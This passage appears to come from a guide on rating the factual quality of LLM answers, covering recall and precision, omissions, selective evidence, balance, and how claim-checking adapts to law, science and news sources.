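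Jafari and colleagues conclude that LLMs are better at avoiding unsupported claims than at including the relevant facts. But in one of the three sets of questions, three of the six models had higher recall (the share of relevant facts included) than precision (the share of claims that are supported). Recall also depends on the documents. If none of them mentions a risk, omitting it does not lower an answer's recall.

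DISCERN's questions on risks, alternatives and the outcome without treatment can also catch omissions without such a list. But an answer can get full marks on the risk question by mentioning just one risk, so recall better measures how much is missing.

Selective use of evidence is harder to detect. *Are the UK's vitamin C recommendations evidence-based?* objects that official British recommendations from 1991 cited none of 18 earlier placebo-controlled trials, all of which found shorter or milder colds with at least 1,000 mg of the vitamin a day. Every statement in a document can have support even if the document omits trials that point the other way. The choice of trials may also be disputed, and a member of the group behind the recommendations has criticised a later analysis of such trials as biased.

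Raters also need to judge balance across the whole answer. All ten claims in an answer about an operation can be supported even though nine describe its benefits and only one, in the last line, describes its risks. DISCERN's questions on balance and on the choice of treatments address this, so a rater should use them alongside the claim checks.

### Law, science and news

Most of the steps also work for other subjects. A rater can split a legal answer, a science article or a news summary into claims and check that each source exists, supports the claim and is current. DISCERN's questions on aims, balance and uncertainty also apply in these fields, but its questions on treatment do not. Strength of evidence is the hardest part to adapt, because medical grades mostly concern whether a treatment works. The table lists possible substitutes.

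| Field | Instead of graded medical evidence | What makes a source out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether the statute or ruling is binding in that place | Repeal, amendment or a later ruling |
| Science | Study design, size of the uncertainty, replication | Retraction or better data |
| News | First-hand documents, independent confirmation, an accountable publisher | Later events or a correction |

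In law, a court decision can be real and accurately described in the answer, yet have no force because it comes from another country or a higher court has overturned it. The wording step still applies. A claim that "the law requires" something needs a binding source, while a claim that "a court might decide" something can rest on a legal commentary.

For news, Niwa and colleagues have tested one possible substitute, which is to accept evidence only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains. The list includes the sites of government bodies, universities, members of Japan's newspaper association and listed companies. They excluded blogs, because it is not always clear who is responsible for the content, and two fact-checking sites, because these might have revealed the verdict.

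Such a list is easy to apply consistently, but it is based on the publisher rather than the page. It also allows a company's statements about its own products, which would count against a health page under the iWISE item on independence. Other countries would need their own lists.

Min and colleagues suggest that their method could use news archives or scientific papers instead of Wikipedia. They warn against using it where facts are debatable or sources often conflict, which would rule out many legal questions and much of the science that reaches the news. On such questions, a rater can still check whether an answer reports each side's position correctly, but not which side is right.
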